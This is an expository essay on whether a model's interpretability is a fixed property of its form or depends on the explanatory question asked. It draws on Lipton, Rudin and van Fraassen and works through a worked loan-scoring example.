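# Is interpretability a fixed property of a model, or does it depend on the question asked?

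## What interpretability and transparency mean

Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model. A model is a function that turns an input, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as a score or a decision. Transparency is the extent to which people can find out how a machine or a person reached a decision, and opacity is the lack of transparency. Both interpretability and transparency come up when software helps make decisions about credit, bail, hiring or medical treatment, and people disagree about both.

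Researchers disagree about whether a model can be interpretable in itself, in the way it can be large, or only to a particular user or with respect to a particular question. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance and transparency in large language models, calls interpretability an inherent quality of the model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) instead defines it relative to a user, and accepts the consequence that any function is interpretable in principle, even if not every user will find it easy to understand. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call interpretability "primarily a feature of the *form*" of a model, yet their abstract describes it as a deliberate modelling choice and not an inherent property. These descriptions can be consistent, since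 a builder can choose a model's form, but they leave open whether the form is interpretable in itself or only for some purpose. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that the answer depends on what explanation and understanding are, which philosophers of science have debated for decades.

The other dispute is over whether a machine's decision is more transparent than a person's. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that it can be, provided the law requires firms to keep the training data and other components and hand them over for examination. An investigator can then change one feature of a job applicant, run the algorithm again and see whether the result changes. Nobody can do that with a manager, who may lie about her reasons or not know them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes the claim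 more bluntly, calling judges black boxes and algorithms transparent "when they are interpretable". That condition links the two disputes, because anyone who accepts it needs to know what "interpretable" means.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) notes that lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm. It also grants that when an algorithm gives a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, people can test exactly what would have changed the outcome, which is rarely possible with human judgment. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) raises the worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain kinds of situation.

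### Models, parameters and training

A model's parameters are numbers that its builders initially leave unspecified, and training sets their values. By the definition Gambhir and colleagues use, Newton's law of gravitation is also a model, with the gravitational constant as a parameter, and a machine-learned model is the same sort of thing with many more parameters.

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes supervised learning, the most familiar kind of training. The builders collect past cases with known outcomes, such as loan applications and a record of who repaid. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the gap between the model's outputs and the recorded outcomes. The builders hold back some of the cases as a test set to check whether the model does well on inputs that were not used in training.

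"The algorithm" can therefore mean either of two things, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the trainer and the screener. The trainer takes in data and produces a model, and the screener is the finished model that scores each applicant. The question of how an applicant came to score 4 is about the screener, while the question of why a steady job counts for 2 is about the trainer, the data and the people who chose them.

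Three types of model recur in arguments about interpretability.

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. If the model is used to make a decision, its builders also set a threshold that the total must reach.

A decision tree is a branching sequence of questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the tree's output. To classify a case, a person follows one path from the top to a leaf and can ignore the rest of the tree.

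A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple operation (such as replacing negative results with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. A single unit is about as hard to understand as a linear model with the same inputs. A large network is much harder to understand because it has billions of weights and each layer works on the outputs of the one before. A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

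### A loan rule and two applicants

A small linear model is enough to show most of what is in dispute. Suppose that a bank asks five yes/no questions of everyone who applies for a loan, awards points for each "yes", and approves the loan if the points come to 5 or more. Writing 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the rule is:

3 × stable income + 2 × steady job + 2 × no past default + 1 × savings + 1 × guarantor ≥ 5

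Two people apply for a loan. Applicant A, perhaps a pensioner, has a stable income and a clean record but nothing else on the list. Applicant B has a secure job, savings and a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not. But B's income is unstable because the job pays commission, and B once defaulted on a debt.

| Feature | Points for "yes" | Applicant A | Applicant B |
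|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 3 | yes | no |
| Steady job | 2 | no | yes |
| No past default | 2 | yes | no |
| Savings | 1 | no | yes |
| Guarantor | 1 | no | yes |
| Total and decision | | 5, approved | 4, refused |

The bank may have fitted these weights to its repayment records, or a committee may have chosen them. The function is the same either way, and so is anything that follows from the function alone. The bank could also draw the same rule as a decision tree without changing any decisions.

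The example is simpler than real credit scoring but resembles it. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression (a linear model that converts its total into a probability) and cited interpretability as a reason. According to Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, the most common models in financial risk scoring still add up a contribution from each feature, and each contribution depends on the band that the applicant's value falls into.

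### Explanations and the questions they answer

Räz takes a working definition from the philosophy of science, on which an explanation is an answer to a why-question. He allows exceptions, since a person who asks which data about her went into a decision also wants part of an explanation. Mittelstadt observes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that many machine-learning researchers use the word differently, calling a whole second model an "explanation" if it is simpler than the first and roughly reproduces its outputs. He thinks such a model is better regarded as a tool from which people can derive explanatory statements.

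One refusal can prompt very different questions. About B's, someone might ask:

- What would have had to be different for B to get the loan?
- Which facts about B settled the matter, whatever the remaining answers had been?
- How common is a refusal under this rule?
- Is the rule fair?
- Why does the bank use this rule and not some other?

Each of these is an explanatory question, meaning a definite question about a model or a decision. We can calculate from the five weights what would have changed B's result, but not whether the rule is fair or why the bank adopted it. Mittelstadt finds the same range of questions in criminal justice, where someone a system has scored as high risk may want to know why, but may equally want to know how its makers trained it, on which data, and what justifies using it at all.

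Researchers sort explanations by their scope. A global explanation covers how a model behaves over all its inputs. For the loan rule, the list of weights and the threshold is a complete global explanation. A local explanation covers a single output, such as that A's stable income and clean record together earned exactly the 5 points required. Räz remarks that global information about a model is enough to work out what it would do with any particular input, so local explanations would be superfluous if people could always understand the global one. They can't with a large network, so local explanations are often the only ones available, and these may not hold from one input to the next. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. The map may look quite different after a change to a single pixel.

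Explanations also differ in where they come from. With the loan rule, the model itself is the explanation. A post hoc explanation is one that someone produces after training, often by a separate method. One popular technique takes a single input to a complicated model, observes the model's outputs for similar inputs, and fits a small linear model to them. Another trains a second network to write sentences about the first one's choices. Lipton adds that if human beings are interpretable at all, it is in this post hoc sense, because people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another.

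### How authors use the words

These terms have no standard definitions. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers used "interpretability" as if it were a technical term although it had no agreed meaning, and he asked authors to define it before making claims about it. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others treat them as synonyms. In interviews with people in industry and academia for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 took interpretability to mean understanding the model's inner workings, regardless of any specific output. Mittelstadt also counts how a particular result came about as a question of interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to existing scientific knowledge.

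The meaning of "transparency" varies even more. Lipton uses it for understanding how a model works, whether the whole model, its parts or its training algorithm, which makes it one kind of interpretability. Mittelstadt uses it for information about the people and institutions that design, test and govern a system. *Tracing the Data Trail* uses it for disclosure, meaning that the developer has published the parameters and users can observe the additional features, such as filters. Zhong and colleagues call a model transparent if outsiders can see it or reconstruct it from a few queries. They want to prevent this because a lender loses something of value if competitors can copy its model.

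Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once each word has one meaning. If the bank keeps its five weights secret, the rule is just as easy to understand for anyone allowed to see it, but B can't find out anything about the refusal. If a different bank publishes every weight of a neural network with a billion parameters, B can look up any of them without understanding the network any better. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people use "black box" both for a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. The two problems have different remedies, because disclosing a complicated function does little to make it understandable.

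### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor human performance can establish faithfulness. They think researchers should measure faithfulness by degrees, because researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model.

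A second model can also match a model's predictions while misrepresenting how they were made. Rudin discusses models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, but it would explain them by a factor the first model did not use.

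The law makes this a practical concern in consumer credit. American lenders who turn someone down must state their principal reasons in an adverse action notice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring those reasons to be faithful. But a faithful reason can still obscure how the decision was made. Under Zhong and colleagues' proposed definition, a lender whose rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000 may tell a young applicant that the reason was an income below $5,000 and an age of 20 or less. The statement is true of everyone it covers, but it hides the fact that age made no difference.

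The accepted tests of faithfulness also do not always agree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three can be applied to the loan rule, with the bank's decision as the output and a "no" replacing any deleted feature. The sufficiency test keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the decision stays the same. The comprehensiveness test deletes those features and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose an applicant with a stable income, a steady job and savings scores 6 and gets the loan, and the explanation is "because of the steady job". Without the job, the total is 4 and the bank refuses the loan, so the explanation passes the comprehensiveness test. With only the job, the total is 2 and the bank also refuses, so the explanation fails the sufficiency test.

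The loan rule in that exercise was fully visible and easy to follow, so better access to the model would not remove the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, especially what someone claims about the model in giving an explanation and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. They argue that a lender or an auditor has to justify those choices by the setting in which the explanation will be used.

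## The view that interpretability belongs to the model

Anyone who can add single digits can apply the five-question loan rule, but nobody could work through a network with a billion weights by hand. Those who think that interpretability belongs to the model attribute this difference to how many parts each function has and how those parts combine. They think it doesn't depend on who is asking or what they want to know. They can still accept that interpretability has something to do with people. Legibility, for example, depends on what human eyes can make out, but it is still a property of the handwriting, so a clear letter remains legible even if one reader has lost her glasses.

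Gambhir and colleagues take this view in their June 2026 review of machine learning in physics. They hold that interpretability comes mainly from how a model's output depends on its inputs and parameters, whatever the parameters' values. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as easy to understand if the gravitational constant were 1. Likewise, if the bank raised the points for savings from 1 to 2, different people would get loans, but the rule would be no harder to follow. They make an exception for special values such as zero, which would remove savings from the rule.

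People who hold this view compare interpretability to description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Other measures of a model's form are size (the number of parameters, rules or leaves), sparsity (how few of the available inputs the model uses) and depth (the longest chain of questions in a tree, or the number of layers in a network). Someone inspecting the model can read off these three measures, but no general procedure can find the shortest program.

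One of Gambhir and colleagues' own comparisons shows another weakness of description length. They liken a deep network to a pseudo-random number generator, a program that follows fixed rules but produces output that looks random. People can read all of its code and still be unable to predict its output. Yet such a program can be very short, so if a short description were enough to make a function interpretable, the generator would be among the most interpretable functions there are.

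### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton separates three ways of understanding how a model works, and calls them kinds of transparency.

Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's output for a given input. In Lipton's strict version, someone must be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He points out that a large model can require little work for one prediction. A decision tree that asks 20 yes/no questions along every path has more than a million leaves, but classifying one applicant takes only 20 answers.

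Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The loan rule is also decomposable, since the 3 is the number of points for a stable income.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably settles on a unique solution, but Lipton notes that there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Algorithmic transparency cannot be a property of the finished function, since a committee could choose the same five loan weights without any training. Simulatability and decomposability are better candidates for properties of the model.

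### Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models

Rudin wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use models that are interpretable from the start. She describes these as models whose form is constrained so that they are useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain. For example, a lender might require that an applicant's score never fall when income rises.

Her main complaint about post hoc explanations is that they usually come from a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it and discard the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which explanations to trust. This is a good argument against imitations, but not against a true statement about a single decision. The statement that B scored 4 and needed 5 is incomplete, but it isn't wrong.

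Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on more than 130 factors and that the American justice system used widely for bail and parole decisions when she wrote. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rival model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. Size also has a disadvantage that doesn't depend on who reads the model. Rudin points out that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

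COMPAS is a weaker example of a function too complicated to understand. Rudin says that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published the model.

CORELS works by choosing the list of rules that minimises the following sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Training therefore optimises a measure of the model's form, the number of rules, along with the error, though someone still has to choose λ.

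Rudin denies that such limits generally make models less accurate when the data have meaningful features, such as income or previous offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Her team made significant improvements by interpreting the results and then correcting the data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest that simple models may do so well because many problems may have a large set of different models whose error is close to the minimum, and a large set is more likely to include an interpretable one.

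*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that sparse regressions and short rule lists cannot adequately model many interesting problems. Gambhir and colleagues likewise think that interpretable models are less expressive, meaning that they can represent a smaller range of functions. Rudin can accept both points. No short list of rules could capture the structure of language, but a bank with a few meaningful facts about each applicant may not need a more expressive model.

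### Ranking models without naming a question

People will call the three-rule list more interpretable than a large neural network without first asking what anyone wants to know. Gambhir and colleagues rank many kinds of model this way. They put Newton's law and other formulas with few parameters at the top, then ensembles of decision trees and similar methods, then deep networks, and proprietary models at the bottom. They warn that the ranking is subjective, because users decide what they can interpret.

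Proprietary models rank last because they are secret, whatever their form. A company could move a simple one up the ranking just by publishing it.

Agreement about extreme cases is also weak evidence for a single underlying property. The three-rule list has fewer inputs than the network, fewer parts and simpler connections between them, so it is more interpretable on any measure. Those measures could still disagree about two models when each is simpler in a different respect. People may also have an unstated question in mind, such as what the model will do with the next case.

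### Something to check on the model

Engineers and regulators have a practical reason to want interpretability to be a property of the model, since they can count a model's rules before anyone uses it but cannot interview every future user. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* describes how researchers developed rules for assessing children after blunt torso injuries. They limited each model to fewer than 10 logical steps so that it could be used in real time. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* reports that many in finance have resisted black boxes, and that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, has formalised this resistance in its model risk guidelines.

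Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Officials could not enforce either version without a way to tell which models are interpretable.

A limit of 10 steps is easy to check, but the choice of 10 depends on who uses the rule and how much time they have. Rudin's argument for sparsity similarly relies on a finding that people can handle only about seven things at once. A defender could fairly answer that the number of steps still belongs to the model, just as police measure only a car's speed even though the speed limit depends on the road and the drivers. The number of steps is then a predictor of whether people will understand a model, and only experiments can show how good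 a predictor it is.

### Protection against convincing falsehoods

If users' satisfaction were enough to make a model interpretable, a persuasive but false explanation could make it interpretable. Rudin shows how easily saliency maps might mislead users in this way. For one picture of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the husky map might well think she knew why the network had recognised a husky.

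Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake by trusting an imitation of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model, with race as one of its inputs, to COMPAS's outputs and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Nobody would need to imitate the three-rule list, because anyone can read it and see which facts it uses.

People who read a model directly don't risk relying on an inaccurate copy of it, but they can still explain its outcomes poorly. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue in *No silver bullet* that the reasons people read off decision trees and rule lists can include any number of features that the outcome did not require.

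The danger of false explanations is also a reason to insist on faithfulness, which is a relation between an explanation and a model. People who think interpretability depends on the question can insist on it too, by requiring true answers. The argument therefore rules out defining interpretability by user satisfaction, but it gives no reason to define it by the model's form rather than by the questions asked.

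### Large linear models and small networks

Lipton denies that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. Suppose a bank replaces its five questions with 5,000, each with its own weight. Nobody could keep the whole rule in mind, and scoring one applicant by hand would take hours. A neural network with the original five inputs and two units in its middle layer needs only 15 numbers: five weights and a constant for each unit, and two weights and a constant for the output. A person could work through it in a few minutes. Lipton makes the same point about unwieldy lists of rules and deep decision trees.

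Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts this but replies that every kind of model becomes harder to understand as the number of inputs grows. This seems right. The 5,000-question rule and the small network differ in form, and a measure of size would rank the network as simpler. Lipton's example refutes the claim that all linear models are interpretable, but one can hold that interpretability depends on a model's form without making that claim.

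His point about processed features is harder to answer. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, whereas linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to perform as well. If the bank calculated "stable income" from three years of account records with a formula that only its analysts understood, the weight would still be 3, but the loan officer would no longer know what earns the 3 points. Even a familiar feature can have a misleading weight. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

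Räz sets such problems aside because they concern understanding the world with a model, and he is interested in understanding the model itself. This works for the flu example, where the sum is clear and the mistake is treating a weight as a medical effect. It works less well for obscure features. If the bank relabelled its five columns V1 to V5, the function would be the same, but B would learn nothing from hearing that V1 and V3 were missing. Gambhir and colleagues can say that the relabelled rule is still interpretable and has lost only its explainability, their word for a model's connection to existing knowledge. But on that view, a model can be perfectly interpretable even if nobody can use it to tell an applicant anything about her application.

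### Why simplicity has more than one measure

Räz finds that linear models and small decision trees are both easy to understand, but in different ways. In a linear model, each input makes its own contribution, which is the same everywhere. A guarantor adds 1 point to every applicant's score, so someone who has seen the effect once knows it for all cases. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives each region an output. Knowing how it behaves in one region doesn't tell a reader how it behaves in another, so the reader has to start with the whole division and work down to the individual regions.

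The loan rule can be written as a tree or a points table. A tree could ask about income first, then the job, past default, savings and a guarantor, stopping as soon as the result is certain. It would have nine questions and ten leaves, and three answers would be enough to approve A or refuse B. But the question about a guarantor would appear in two places, and nothing in the tree would show that a guarantor always counts for the same amount. The tree and the points table compute the same function, so if interpretability belonged to the function alone, they would be equally interpretable, even though each makes something easy to see that the other does not. Räz himself says that people grasp a function through the form used to represent it.

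He also looks for a mathematical property that could explain why both kinds of model are interpretable, and finds none. Small trees need not be linear or continuous, and their output can both rise and fall as an input increases. When the inputs and output are numbers, the only functions in both families are constants, which give every case the same output.

More flexible models don't bring the two kinds of simplicity together. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve but still adds up the separate contributions. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) let inputs interact but build everything from straight-line pieces. Builders prune a MARS model with a penalty that counts both variables and splits, and Räz observes that no theory determines how to weight them. Two builders could therefore choose different models as the best compromise between accuracy and simplicity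 without either being mistaken.

Räz ends with four dimensions along which interpretability varies: the number of possible inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the effect of a single input can be, and how much the inputs interact. Deep networks are hard to interpret on all four, which explains why people agree that they are hard to interpret overall. For other models, the dimensions can conflict. A fairly small decision tree may contain complicated interactions and still be easy to follow because it handles them one yes/no question at a time. Räz concludes that a single degree of interpretability is hard to define and may not exist. This complicates Rudin's proposed law, which depends on a line between interpretable models and the rest.

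### Whether the word has a clear meaning

In her 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Krishnan doubts that the word has a clear meaning or names an important problem in its own right. According to Beisbart and Räz, she argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as justifying a model, finding discrimination, or combining a model's output with human judgement. Since people can describe those goals without using the word, she concludes, they should pursue them directly.

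Räz answers that interpretability can take different forms without being unclear. Different theorems need different methods of proof, but mathematicians can still check each proof by clear standards. Similarly, researchers can specify separately what someone understands about a linear model and about a decision tree. This is a good defence of the word "interpretable", but it gives up the idea that the word means the same thing for every kind of model.

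Beisbart and Räz add that interpretability may be valuable in itself and that, like money, it may be useful for many purposes. The comparison with money is plausible for small models. A judge who can read a risk rule can see whether it mentions race and whether it already counts the seriousness of the current charge, which Rudin points out COMPAS does not. The same short rule would help with two of Krishnan's goals. One approximate account of a large network is much less certain to help with both.

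### Interpretability within one domain

Defenders of the view disagree about whether one definition can cover every field. Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability without reference to data or to knowledge of any domain. Rudin thinks that there can be no all-purpose definition, because a constraint that helps in one field may be useless in another. Rudin and colleagues make this their first principle: an interpretable model obeys constraints specific to its domain, which make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They generalise the sum that CORELS minimises:

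average loss + C × interpretability penalty

The builders choose a penalty that suits the field, and C sets its weight relative to accuracy. They may also impose strict limits on the model's form. The penalty usually includes the number of features or rules when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as loan applications, but generally not when they are photographs, since a classifier that used only a few pixels would hardly be easier to understand. For images, Rudin and colleagues recommend other constraints, such as requiring a network to compare each picture with known cases.

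This narrower claim meets Lipton's demand that authors define interpretability before they call a model interpretable. Once a hospital has settled on a penalty, it can score any two models, and the scores will be the same whoever calculates them. But people must choose the penalty, and they do so with a use in mind. Rudin and colleagues expect builders to revise their definition with experts in the field, sometimes several times, and let the user's preferences determine C.

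Interpretability can also serve several uses within a single field. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem so far as it threatens two purposes: ensuring that a model works beyond its original setting, and helping clinicians make good decisions with it. Rudin describes a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, a label that identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's health. An engineer preparing to install the network in another hospital needs to discover this kind of dependence. A doctor treating one patient may need to know which symptoms the score leaves out. A hospital that uses one penalty for both purposes assumes that the same constraints on the model's form will help the engineer and the doctor.

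## The view that interpretability depends on the question

The engineer and the doctor in the hospital have different questions about the same network. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude from cases like theirs that nobody can say whether a model is interpretable without specifying what they want explained. They take "M is interpretable" to be short for "M is interpretable with respect to Q", where M is a model and Q is an explanatory question. M is interpretable with respect to Q to the extent that a person can use M to answer Q correctly.

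The word "soluble" works in a similar way. People who call salt soluble mean that it dissolves in water, but they leave the water unstated because everyone assumes it. Salt hardly dissolves in oil, so whether it dissolves depends on the solvent as well as its own chemistry. On this view, a model's form may likewise matter a great deal to whether people can answer a given question about it, but the form alone doesn't determine whether they can.

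The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where a similar claim about explanation grew out of the problems of an older theory.

### Explanation as derivation

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the deductive-nomological account of explanation ("nomological" means "having to do with laws"). On this account, people explain an event by deriving it from general laws and the particular conditions at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* calls the idea behind this account "nomic expectability", meaning that the laws and conditions gave good grounds for expecting the event.

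The philosopher Bas van Fraassen works through an example in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* and the chapter after it, both from his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. Someone puts two kilograms of copper at 60°C into three kilograms of water at 20°C, and both settle at 22.5°C. To explain that temperature, a physicist needs the specific heats of copper (0.1) and water (1) and the law that energy is conserved. The copper loses as much heat as the water gains:

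0.1 × 2 × (60 − T) = 1 × 3 × (T − 20)

The only solution is T = 22.5.

B's refusal fits the same pattern. The loan rule serves as the law, B's answers are the conditions, and the refusal follows because 2 + 1 + 1 is less than 5. But the label a large neural network gives an image fits it too, because the network's weights and the image together imply the label. If an explanation required only a derivation, the weights would explain every label as well as the loan rule explains B's refusal, and the only difference would be the length of the calculation.

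The account also fails for simple cases in science. Suppose a 100-foot flagpole casts a 75-foot shadow. Given the angle of the sun, people can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, and this explains why the shadow is that long. They can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but nobody would say that the pole is 100 feet high because its shadow is 75 feet long. The shadow could at most explain how someone knows the height.

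The loan rule has the same asymmetry. A clerk who knows that the bank refused B, and that B has a steady job, savings and a guarantor, can deduce that B's income is unstable and that B once defaulted, because a "yes" on either point would have brought the total above 5. But the refusal is not why B's income is unstable.

A derivation can also rely on something irrelevant. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon about a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so it follows that this man will too, but the pills are not the reason. And some good explanations give no grounds for expecting the event. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by earlier untreated syphilis, because only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. But few of them do, so the doctor could not have predicted it.

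### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), van Fraassen treats explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and the context in which someone asks for the explanation. He thinks the discussion went wrong by leaving out the context. In his view, an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Just as a woman is a daughter only in relation to her parents, ordinary descriptive information is an explanation only in relation to a question.

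He identifies a why-question with three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact the person asks about. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the person wants.

People can ask several questions about the same topic. Someone may ask why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, and the answer may be that Eve offered him an apple. Someone else may ask why he ate the apple rather than refusing it, and that answer has to mention his motives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the alternatives that did not happen "foils" and describes explaining, very roughly, as showing what picked out the actual fact from the possibilities.

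Two questions can also share a topic but differ in the relevance relation. For example, a person can answer "Why does blood circulate through the body?" with a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

Van Fraassen defines a direct answer as one that is complete and adds nothing extra. For a why-question, a direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". This answer is true if P is true, every other member of X is false, and A is true. It counts as an answer to the question only if A bears the relation R to P and X. The word "because" signals only that A is the requested kind of reason.

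Some why-questions should therefore be rejected rather than answered. Each why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that at least one relevant reason is true. If the bank refused both B and B's cousin, nobody can explain why it refused B rather than the cousin. If B asks why B's postcode led the bank to refuse the loan, the right response is that the rule doesn't use postcodes.

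### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen tells a story that seems to reverse the flagpole case. A guest at a French country house complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace at teatime, and asks why the shadow has to be so long. His host, the Chevalier, answers that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the place where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 that year, so he made the tower 175 feet high, and its height and the course of the sun determine the length of the shadow.

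That night a housemaid tells the guest something else. The Chevalier once killed a maid he loved, and the tower marks the spot. It had to be so high because he vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love.

Both accounts use the same geometry. The Chevalier explains the length of the shadow by the height of the tower, while the housemaid explains the height by the shadow. Van Fraassen says the relevance relation has changed, since the housemaid is giving the builder's purpose.

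One could object that the Chevalier's wish for a long shadow explains the height, and that he had this wish before the tower or its shadow existed. This seems right, so the story doesn't show that a shadow can be responsible for the height of the thing that casts it. It does show that we have to mention the shadow to explain the tower's purpose, even though we have to mention the tower to explain how the shadow comes about.

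### How to rank answers

A relevant answer can still be a bad one. Van Fraassen judges answers against K, the theories and facts that people accept in the context, which vary with who is asking and who is listening. He is less confident about this part of his theory than about the rest.

One test is how probable A is, given K. If K implies that A is false, the answer is ruled out.

Another test is how far A favours the topic over the alternatives. To apply it, people have to set aside their knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise its probability would be 1 whatever A was. An answer does best if, together with the remaining background knowledge, it implies the topic and rules out the alternatives. Otherwise, it does well if it shifts probability towards the topic. An answer can make the topic less probable and still be good, if it leaves the topic much more probable than alternatives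 that were previously just as probable.

The last test compares A with other possible answers, and one of them may make A irrelevant. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, so "Janet is a woman" seems to help explain why it rejected her. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to the departments that reject more people. Once we know that Janet applied to study history, learning that she is a woman doesn't change the probability that the university rejected her. Her choice of department "screens off" her sex, so it is the better answer.

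The same test applies to loans. If young applicants are less likely to have savings and a guarantor, "B is young" may predict refusal fairly well. But B's five answers screen off B's age, because once the answers are known, the rule's decision is the same at any age.

Van Fraassen has no formula for combining the tests, and he doubts that one would be worth having. So even when the question is fixed, people may be unable to rank two answers that do well on different tests.

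### Three questions about one refusal

Changing the contrast class changes what B needs to know.

*Why did the bank refuse B rather than accept B?* B was one point short. A stable income would have raised B's score to 7, and a clean record would have raised it to 6, so either would have been enough to get the loan. The bank therefore refused B because of the unstable income and the past default. A loan officer needs the rule and B's application to give this answer.

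*Why did the bank refuse B rather than B's neighbour?* Suppose the neighbour has a stable income and a steady job, but once defaulted and has neither savings nor a guarantor. The neighbour scores 5 and gets the loan. The bank refused B rather than the neighbour because the neighbour has a stable income and B does not. The past default was part of the answer to the previous question, but it doesn't explain the difference here, because both applicants have defaulted. B's savings and guarantor don't explain it either, since they count in B's favour. To work this out, the loan officer needs the neighbour's application, which is in neither the rule nor B's file, and which the bank may have to keep confidential.

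*Why does the bank use this rule rather than another?* If savings earned 2 points instead of 1, B would have scored 5 and got the loan, so B may reasonably want to know why they earn only 1. If the bank fitted the weights, the answer lies in its records and training procedure, and if a committee chose them, it lies in the committee's reasons. The rule is the same either way, so nobody could find the answer by studying the rule, however simple it is.

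Someone who thinks that interpretability belongs to the model can reply that this last question is about the bank. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it already restricts which questions count. They could also correctly point out that anyone who has the two applications can answer the other two questions easily, so the loan rule seems equally interpretable with respect to each. To show that a model can be interpretable with respect to one question and not another, one question has to be easy to answer from the model and another hard; it isn't enough that their answers differ. The tree and the points table for the loan rule give a mild example, since the constant effect of a guarantor is obvious only in the table. Computer scientists have found stronger examples by turning such questions into formal queries and measuring how hard each is to answer.

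Räz warns that a contrast can leave out what most needs explaining. Someone who asks which small changes to an application would reverse a bank's decision takes the model for granted and considers only how the applicant should change. It may be more important to ask whether the bank should use a different model. Räz also denies that every explanation needs a contrast. If someone asks only how the decision was made, and the model is linear with few inputs, the bank can answer fully by describing the model.

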